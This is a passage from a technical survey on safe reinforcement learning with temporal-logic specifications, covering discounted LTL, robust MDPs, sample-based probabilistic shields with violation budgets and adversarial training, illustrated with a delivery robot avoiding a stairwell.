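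The two logics differ on combined formulas. Take *always p and eventually not p*, which is a contradiction in ordinary LTL, so every policy scores 0. Suppose p means "out of the stairwell" and the robot can enter the stairwell whenever it likes. If it enters at step k, the discounted formula has the value

min(1 − λᵏ, λᵏ).

The value is highest when both terms are about ½, at k = ln ½ / ln λ. For λ = 0.99, the robot waits 69 steps, enters the stairwell and scores 0.4998. In geometric LTL the two operators expire independently, so the terms multiply and the maximum is 0.25. A designer who writes contradictory rules by mistake gets a best value of 0 in ordinary LTL, which should alert her. A best value of ½ is less of a warning, because a consistent task that takes 69 steps has the same value.

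Discounting can also reverse the ranking of two policies on a consistent task. For *eventually always at the hatch*, if both operators use the same λ, a stay of m steps that begins at step n has value λⁿ(1 − λᵐ), and a run's value is the highest value among its stays. At λ = 0.99, a robot that arrives at step 10 and leaves permanently 500 steps later scores 0.90. A robot that arrives at step 30 and stays forever scores only 0.74, even though it is the only one of the two that satisfies the original formula.

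### How much the robot has to remember

In the contradictory example, the robot has to count to 69, or to 693 when λ = 0.999. Finite memory is always enough to act optimally for ordinary LTL, but Alur and colleagues prove that it is not always enough when a formula contains different discount factors.

Suppose the robot waits for a lift that comes with a fixed probability at each step. The lift takes it to a ward, from which it can go to a dock whenever it likes. The formula asks for a long, early stay on the ward, *eventually always on the ward*, and also for *eventually at the dock*. "Eventually" in the ward part has the discount factor λ₁, and the other operators have a larger factor λ₂. If the robot waits k₀ steps for the lift and stays k₁ steps on the ward, the value is

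min( λ₁^k₀ (1 − λ₂^k₁), λ₂^(k₀+k₁) ).

A longer stay raises the first term and lowers the second, so the best stay makes them about equal. With λ₁ = 0.9 and λ₂ = 0.99, the best stay is about 127 steps after a wait of 10, 475 after a wait of 50 and 948 after a wait of 100. The wait can be any length, so no finite counter is enough. But very long waits are rare, and for any ε > 0 some finite-memory policy is ε-optimal.

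If λ₁ and λ₂ are equal, the wait lowers both terms by the same factor, so the best stay doesn't depend on the wait. Alur and colleagues prove that with one common discount factor, every formula can be converted into a discounted reward machine whose total reward on each run equals the formula's value. The robot then needs only the machine's finite memory, and standard planners for discounted rewards can find an optimal policy.

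They build the machine piece by piece. For a simple statement, it checks the first state and then gives either 1 − λ at every step or 0 at every step. "Not" replaces each reward r with 1 − λ − r, and "next" puts a step without reward in front. "Or" is harder because it takes the larger of two totals, and which one is larger may not be clear for some time. The machine runs both parts and stores the gap between their totals after n steps, divided by λⁿ. The remaining rewards add at most λⁿ to either total, so when the stored number reaches 1, the part that is behind can't overtake the other and the machine drops it. For "eventually φ", the machine starts a copy of φ's machine at every step and drops the copies that fall too far behind.

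The contradictory formula shows why the machine needs only finite memory. After k steps outside the stairwell, the "always" part has earned 1 − λᵏ and the "eventually" part has earned nothing. The scaled gap is (1 − λᵏ)/λᵏ, which passes 1 at k = 69 for λ = 0.99. From then on, the "eventually" total is certain to be the smaller, so the machine can stop counting.

In 2023, Alur and colleagues listed computing an optimal policy for a known MDP with different discount factors as an open problem, and it appears to still be open. *DeepLTL* (2024), which trains one policy for many LTL tasks, leaves combining its approach with Alur and colleagues' reward scheme to later work. *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2026) gives an algorithm for a related question about the probability that a discounted sum of rewards hits an exact target. Small additions to these logics can make exact answers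 impossible to compute. Almagor and colleagues prove that if formulas may also average two values, no algorithm can decide in general whether every run scores above a threshold. In practice, though, a nearly optimal policy is usually enough, and planning over a long enough finite horizon can produce one.

### Tolerance for model error

If two runs first differ at step t, the values of a discounted formula on them differ by at most λᵗ, where λ is now the largest discount factor in the formula. By the finite-horizon argument of the second section, paired runs of one policy in two δ-close models with n states diverge with probability at most nδ/2 at each step. The policy's two values therefore differ by at most

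(nδ/2)(λ + λ² + λ³ + …) = nδλ / (2(1 − λ)).

This bound is the same as the simulation lemma's bound for discounted rewards on the scale from 0 to 1, and it holds for every formula of the logic, however deeply nested. Discounted LTL is therefore robust to small changes in the model, including for policies that use the whole history.

It is also PAC-learnable, by the previous section's truncation argument for uniformly continuous objectives. Alur and colleagues choose a horizon T with λᵀ ≤ ε. For λ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, T is 459. With three states and a single statement, the truncated task then has more than 10¹³⁸ states, because each one records the statement's whole history. The resulting sample bound is hardly usable. With a common discount factor, the reward machine works much better.

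The guarantee depends on discounting every operator. The logic of Almagor and colleagues also includes the ordinary operators, so a designer could discount "eventually at the hatch" and leave "always not in the stairwell" undiscounted. That would preserve the safety rule's meaning but bring back the sensitivity to small errors and the impossibility of PAC learning.

### What a late failure costs

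At λ = 0.99, a run that never fails scores 1, and a run that fails at step 1,000 scores 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.99996. A policy that always ends in the stairwell at step 1,000 therefore scores higher than one that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling at the first step and is otherwise safe forever, which scores 0.99990. A planner maximizing this score would choose the certain fall, which comes after 100 seconds at ten decisions a second.

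Approximation makes this worse. A policy that is certain to fall at step 459 scores 0.9901, within 0.01 of perfect, so a PAC learner with ε = 0.01 may return it without violating its guarantee, even if a completely safe policy exists.

The score also mixes the probability of a failure with its timing. A value of 0.95 could mean that a fall is certain at about step 298, or that there is a 5% chance of a fall at the first step and no chance of one later. Alur and colleagues explain the robustness of the two-action example by noting that when δ is small enough, every policy scores highly in both models. The planner can still pick the wrong action, but the discounted formula gives that action a score close to the maximum.

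Slower discounting gives late failures more weight. Almagor and colleagues allow any discount function that strictly decreases to 0, such as 1/(i + 1) at step i. With that function, a fall at step 10,000 lowers the specification's value by about 0.0001, compared with about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ under exponential discounting at λ = 0.99. But the reward machines of Alur and colleagues require exponential discounting.

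### Choosing λ or a fixed horizon

A designer who knows how long the robot will operate can choose λ to match. Let v be a policy's value for the discounted rule "always not in the stairwell", and let q be its probability of falling within N steps. Each of those falls lowers the run's value by at least λᴺ, so 1 − v is at least qλᴺ, and

q ≤ (1 − v) / λᴺ.

For λ = 0.99 and N = 1,000, the bound multiplies the shortfall 1 − v by about 23,000, so even a score of 0.9999 gives no guarantee. With λ = 1 − 1/N, the factor is only about 2.7. For an eight-hour shift at ten decisions a second, N is 288,000 and λ is about 0.9999965. A score of 0.999 then guarantees that the risk of a fall during the shift is at most about 0.27%.

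The alternative is a fixed horizon. Alur and colleagues mention LTLf, a version of LTL for finite runs, which allows simple algorithms. The table shows the value of "always not in the stairwell" for a robot meant to run for 10,000 steps.

| First fall at step | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.9999 | Fixed horizon of 10,000 | Ordinary LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.99996 | 0.095 | 0 | 0 |
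| 10,000 | above 1 − 10⁻⁴³ | 0.632 | 0 | 0 |
| 100,000 | above 1 − 10⁻⁴³ | 0.99995 | 1 | 0 |
| Never | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a safety rule with a known end of operation, the fixed horizon is the better choice because it counts every fall before the end equally and its value is the probability the owner cares about. It also needs slightly less accuracy. Suppose a perfectly safe policy exists, the model has three states, and the owner wants at most a 1% risk of a fall per eight-hour shift. With the fixed horizon, the earlier bound requires δ of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. With λ = 1 − 1/N, the same guarantee requires a loss below 0.0037, which requires δ of about 4 × 10⁻⁹.

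Discounting helps when the end of operation is uncertain or the task has no natural end. Falls after step N still lower the score, so the robot has some reason to finish its shift in a safe position. Discounted LTL also preserves the distinction between *always eventually* and *eventually always*, which disappears on finite runs. If a robot starts in the corridor and is at the hatch on every second step, then at λ = 0.99 "always eventually at the hatch" has value 0.99 and "eventually always at the hatch" has value about 0.01. Other logics preserve this distinction without discounting. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) uses two that build on finite-run techniques but are as expressive as LTL on infinite runs. They can therefore express "always not in the stairwell" in full, but this brings back the original sensitivity to small errors.

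## Guaranteeing a safety rule over a set of possible models

Discounted operators and fixed horizons both change the rule. An owner who wants to keep "always stay out of the stairwell" exactly as written can instead replace the single estimated model with a set of models that she believes contains the true one. She then judges each policy by its lowest probability of satisfying the rule under any model in the set. This is the robust MDP from the section on long-run averages, with an LTL formula in place of the average reward. It is again a game against an adversary who picks the transition probabilities.

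### The best worst-case probability

Wolff, Topcu and Murray (2012), in *Robust Control of Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Temporal Logic Specifications*, gave a method that works for any LTL formula. It forms the product of the MDP and an automaton for the formula, and finds the product states from which the robot can satisfy the formula with probability 1. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case probability of reaching those states. To find it, the planner sets x(s) to 1 in those states and repeats the update

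x(s) = max over a of min over P of Σ P(s, a, s′) x(s′)

everywhere else. Wolff and his co-authors first transform the product so that this procedure converges. To get within ε of the best policy, it takes about log(1/ε) times as long as planning with a single model.

The inner minimum is easy to compute when the set gives an interval for each probability. As Meggendorfer and colleagues describe, the adversary assigns every outcome its lower limit, then gives the remaining probability to the worst outcomes first. For the delivery robot's 100 trials of the short route, the 95% intervals are 0.84 to 0.96 for the hatch, 0.04 to 0.16 for the corridor and 0 to 0.036 for the stairwell. The adversary gives the stairwell its full 0.036.

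Planning for the worst case can change which action a planner chooses. Suppose a waiting robot drifts into the charging room or the stairwell, each with an estimated probability of 0.0005 per step, and each estimate is accurate to within 20%. The estimated chance of ending up in the charging room is 0.5, but the worst case is 0.0004/(0.0004 + 0.0006), or 0.4. If another option is known to succeed with probability 0.45, a planner that trusts the estimates waits, while one that plans for the worst case takes the other option.

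The method uses only the possible transitions to work out where success is certain, so every model in the set must have the same support. An example by Meggendorfer and colleagues shows that without this condition there may be no worst model. In terms of the robot, suppose that at each step of waiting it falls with probability p and reaches the charging room with probability p², with p between 0 and 0.1. For p > 0, it eventually falls with probability 1/(1 + p), which is 0.91 at p = 0.1 and 0.999 at p = 0.001. At p = 0 it never falls. The risk therefore approaches 1 as p approaches 0, but no model in the set has a risk of 1. If the set is closed and all its models have the same support, a worst model exists, and the adversary gains nothing by changing its choice during the run.

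### From a best policy to a shield

A policy with the highest worst-case probability of safety would never use the short route. But the owner probably wants as many deliveries as possible while keeping the risk of a fall within some limit p, say 5%. She can then maximise the discounted reward among the policies that satisfy the safety formula with probability at least 1 − p. Discounting applies only to the deliveries, so a late fall counts as much as an early one.

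A shield enforces the limit while a learning algorithm optimizes reward. Earlier probabilistic shields needed the exact transition probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build a shield from samples, starting with a confidence interval for every transition probability. All the intervals must hold at once, so the method divides the permitted error probability among them. One of their test environments has 225 states and 5 actions, which gives 253,125 combinations of state, action and next state. Suppose an outcome never occurs in 1,000 trials. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on its probability is 0.37% for that interval alone, and it rises only to 1.6% when all 253,125 intervals must hold together.

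An automaton then tracks whether the run has already violated the formula. In its product with the set of models, the planner computes a function β with β(s) = 1 after a violation and

β(s) ≥ min over a of max over P of Σ P(s, a, s′) β(s′)

in all other states. Any such β(s) is an upper limit on the risk that the robot must accept from s, if it plays as safely as possible against the worst model. The smallest such function gives that risk exactly. The construction requires β to be at most p in the initial state.

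### One step of the budget

While the robot runs, the shield keeps a violation budget y, the probability of a violation that the agent may still use up. It starts at p. With each action, the agent also proposes a budget v(s′) for every possible next state. The proposal must be at least β(s′), so it is 1 for any state where the rule is already broken. The shield accepts the action if

max over P of Σ P(s, a, s′) v(s′) ≤ y.

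An agent may also choose between actions at random, and the shield then averages the left side over them.

Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 5%, and the owner knows that the long route can't lead to the stairwell. Then β is 0 in the corridor and at the hatch. On the short route, 100 trials without a fall leave a risk of up to 3.6%. If the robot proposes the same budget m for the corridor and the hatch, the condition is

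0.036 × 1 + 0.964 × m ≤ 0.05,

so m can be at most 0.0145. The shield therefore allows the trip, and a robot that survives it continues with a budget of 1.45%. That isn't enough for a second trip, which could use up 3.6%. But the robot can choose the short route with probability 0.4 and the long route otherwise, since 0.4 × 0.036 is just under 0.0145. Its budget is then spent, and it has to take the long route from then on.

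| Data on the short route | Risk per trip that the shield assumes | Short trips allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trials, no falls | 3.6% | 1.4 |
| 10,000 trials, 200 falls | 2.3% | 2.2 |
| Exact probabilities | 2% | 2.5 |

The fractions are the probabilities of one last trip. With the shield in the first row, the true risk of ever falling is 2.8%, well within the limit. The point estimate of the risk from the same 100 trials is zero, so a shield based on that estimate would allow the short route forever, and the robot would be certain to fall.

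The budget covers the robot's whole life, so even perfect knowledge allows few trips by the short route. An owner who finds this too strict could refill the budget every morning, but the limit on the risk would then grow to 40% over ten days. The budget still permits more than a fixed list of allowed actions for each state, which Reed and Lahijanian used in a 2025 shield for interval models. Such a list would have to ban the short route altogether, because it cannot limit how many times the robot takes that route.

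### Why it admits exactly the safe policies

The budget rule keeps the expected budget from rising, whichever probabilities the adversary picks, so the expected budget is at most p at every step. Since the budget is 1 after a violation, the probability of a violation can't exceed p. This argument doesn't depend on what the agent is trying to do, so the limit also holds during training, when its policy may be poor.

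Conversely, any policy whose worst-case risk is at most p can propose, at each step, its own worst-case risk from each next state. These proposals satisfy the budget rule and, if β is exact, are never below β. So the shield admits exactly the safe policies of the robust MDP.

If β is only an upper bound, the shield still admits no unsafe policy but may exclude some safe ones. Suppose β is too high by at most d, and β₀ is its value in the initial state. For total rewards between −B and B, the best admitted policy then loses at most 2Bd/(d + p − β₀). With d = 0.001, p = 0.05 and β₀ = 0.01, that is about 5% of B. (When the shield observes only part of the state, the result needs a further condition: what the shield has seen must determine the full history.)

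The intervals are right with a probability of at least 95%. If they are, the true model belongs to the set, so the risk limit holds in it too. This guarantee reduces reward because it excludes some policies that are safe in the true model but unsafe in another model in the set. Hamel-De le Court et al. bound the loss by mixing such a policy with a more cautious one. Suppose the original policy's risk is 1 percentage point above the limit in the worst model, while a cautious policy stays 4 points below the limit. A robot that starts with the cautious policy one time in five, and otherwise uses the original, meets the limit.

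### Experiments with the robust shield

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield in two versions of three environments.

| Environment | Safety rule | Required probability |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Use the fast download action at most 50 times | 0.5 |
| Media streaming, alternative | Keep a randomly changing danger level at 20 or below | 0.5 |
| Colour bomb grid | Never enter a bomb cell | 0.5 |
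| Colour bomb grid, LTL version | After a bomb, spend two steps in a row with a medic, starting within 10 steps | 0.99 |
| Pacman | Never meet the ghost | 0.95 |
| Slippery Pacman | The same, but 10% of moves go wrong | 0.5 |

They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state, built the shield, then trained an agent with PPO, a standard algorithm for learning policies. They compared four shields. One used the exact probabilities and another used point estimates. The other two were robust shields, one given the true support and one that learned it using a known lower bound on p_min.

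The point-estimate shield often missed the required safety probability at small and moderate sample sizes, although its agents often earned high rewards, for instance in Pacman. Both robust shields met the requirement wherever the method could build them. With few samples, they exceeded it by a wide margin and their agents earned lower rewards. As the number of samples increased, these rewards approached those obtained using the shield with exact probabilities. With very few samples, the intervals in some environments, such as Slippery Pacman, were too wide to guarantee the required probability, so the method could not build a robust shield.

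The paper plots these results as curves and gives no table of violation rates. Each safety measurement uses 15 episodes, so it moves in steps of almost 7 percentage points, and the curves average over three training runs. This is enough to show when a shield falls clearly short of 0.5, but it can hardly distinguish 0.99 from 0.95. For the robust shields, the theorem is therefore better evidence of safety, and the experiments mainly show how much the shields' caution reduces reward. The first media-streaming task is also an easy test, because the agent breaks the rule only through its own choices and errors in the probabilities cannot hide that risk.

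The samples come from a simulator, where the learner can try fatal actions without harm. The guarantee covers the training that follows but not the data collection. Brorholt and Galesloot (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the probabilities while the shielded agent explores. They assume the possible transitions are known, and have to decide when to recompute the shield and how to balance exploration against safety. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies worst-case shields to learning from a fixed data set, and it too uses intervals only for transitions that exist.

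### The two-action example again

Knowledge of the possible transitions is what the method can least do without. In the two-action example, suppose 1,000 trials of each action produce no failure. Both intervals for the risk per step then run from 0 to 0.37%, and the adversary picks 0.37% every time. With h for this risk, β in the good state has to satisfy

β ≥ h + (1 − h)β,

which is possible only if β is 1. The worst-case probability of staying good forever is 0, so no shield exists for any positive threshold. More trials would reduce h, but β would still be 1.

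According to the paper, the shield becomes less restrictive as the set of models shrinks toward the true one. In this example, no shield ever exists as the set shrinks, even when it shrinks toward a model where both actions are perfectly safe. A planner that maximises the worst-case probability does not benefit from the data either, because every policy has a worst-case probability of 0.

Still, this outcome is better than relying on the single estimate that led the robot to dash into the stairwell. If the set of models is wide enough to include the true one, waiting and dashing both have a worst-case value of 0, so the owner learns that her data can't support any guarantee.

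She can get a guarantee by adding one of three assumptions:

- *Known support.* If she knows that a1 can't lead to the bad state, β is 0. The shield then allows a1 forever and rations a2. With enough trials, a known lower limit on p_min can replace this knowledge.
- *A safe place to stop.* Suppose both actions carry a risk of up to 0.37%, but a2 otherwise takes the agent to a room where nothing can go wrong. With a 5% budget, the agent can take 13 steps in all, the last of which must be the move to the room. She still needs to know that the room is perfectly safe, but that is a claim about one place instead of the whole building.
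- *A finite horizon.* To keep the worst-case risk over the whole deployment below 5%, she needs about 72 trials of the action without a failure for every step of the deployment. For an eight-hour shift at ten decisions a second, that is about 21 million trials.

The test environments rely on such assumptions too. In the alternative media-streaming task, the danger level can rise whatever the agent does, so over an infinite run it would pass 20 with probability 1. The task has a finite horizon because the shield's state includes a clock that runs to 100. In the colour bomb grid, the agent slips on 10% of its moves, except in the medic cells, where every action works as intended, so an agent that reaches a medic cell can stay there safely forever.

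### Learning against an adversary

An adversary can also represent disturbances that the designer lists in advance, such as gusts of wind or another robot. In *Toward Assured Autonomy with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt (2024) trains a controller and an adversary together, without building a model. The controller learns to maximise the probability of satisfying an LTL formula, while the adversary learns to minimise it. *Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games* (2021) poses almost the same problem.

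Bozkurt derives the learner's rewards from a parity automaton. In his convention, a run satisfies the formula if the largest state number that occurs infinitely often is odd. With κ possible numbers, a state with an odd number k gives a reward of ε^(κ−k), and a state with an even number gives none. Every state with number k has a discount factor of 1 − ε^(κ−k). As ε approaches 0, the value of each policy approaches its probability of satisfying the formula.

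In one set of experiments, a robot on a grid of 15 cells had to avoid a danger zone forever. It also had to settle at a charger, or stay in a workspace and keep visiting a charger and an assigned area there. The adversary saw each move before choosing a disturbance, and could make the robot slip to the side with probability up to 0.2. In the hardest layout, the robot had to learn to move only left in the column next to the danger zone. A leftward move can slip up or down but not right, so the adversary can never push the robot into danger. A perfect worst-case score is possible here because the designer has ruled out some slips.

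The main difficulty was learning from very small rewards. With ε = 0.01 and five numbers, a state numbered 1 gives a reward of 10⁻⁸ and has a discount factor of 1 − 10⁻⁸. In a layout that forced the robot to rely on such states, the basic method needed about 100 million steps. A variant that Bozkurt calls lazy colour generation learned much faster there and was clearly the best in the hardest layout. An earlier method by Hahn and colleagues failed to converge in either layout, even after a billion steps in the first. Bozkurt scored the learned policies against the optimal adversary, which he computed with a model checker from the full description of the game. The results are therefore reliable worst-case figures for the small grids.

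On a larger grid, the adversary could move the danger zone into the robot's path with probability 0.1, so the best possible worst-case score from the far corner was 0.9. The lazy variant came close to 0.9, while the basic method reached about 0.5. In another game, a second agent hunted the robot. After 512,000 episodes, the robot had learned to stay in its part of the grid unless the hunter was there too, because crossing to the other part carried at least a 20% risk of being trapped.

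Bozkurt also trained a simulated robotic arm to keep touching two balls while avoiding a third, which the adversary could move. The lazy variant again learned best, but the evidence is weaker than for the grids because a model checker can't handle the arm's continuous states. He instead wrote the adversary by hand and judged success from 100-step episodes. An episode of the first task counted as a success if the arm never touched the third ball and was at the other two often enough in the second half of the episode. A policy could pass this test and still have a rare weakness that the hand-written adversary doesn't exploit.

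The thesis also considers an attacker who tampers with the robot's moves but wants to avoid detection. Suppose each move goes wrong with probability 0.1 even without an attack, and an alarm goes off when more than one of the last four moves has gone wrong. Any four consecutive moves then have a 5.2% chance of causing a false alarm, and the first false alarm comes after 47 steps on average. Over an infinite run a false alarm is certain, so an alarm alone can't prove an attack. In Bozkurt's formula, an alarm therefore starts a closer inspection, and the attacker counts as caught only if an attack occurs during that inspection. The controller wins if it completes its task or catches the attacker. Unlike the adversary in a robust MDP, who can choose the worst probabilities at every step without penalty, this attacker risks detection by interfering too often.
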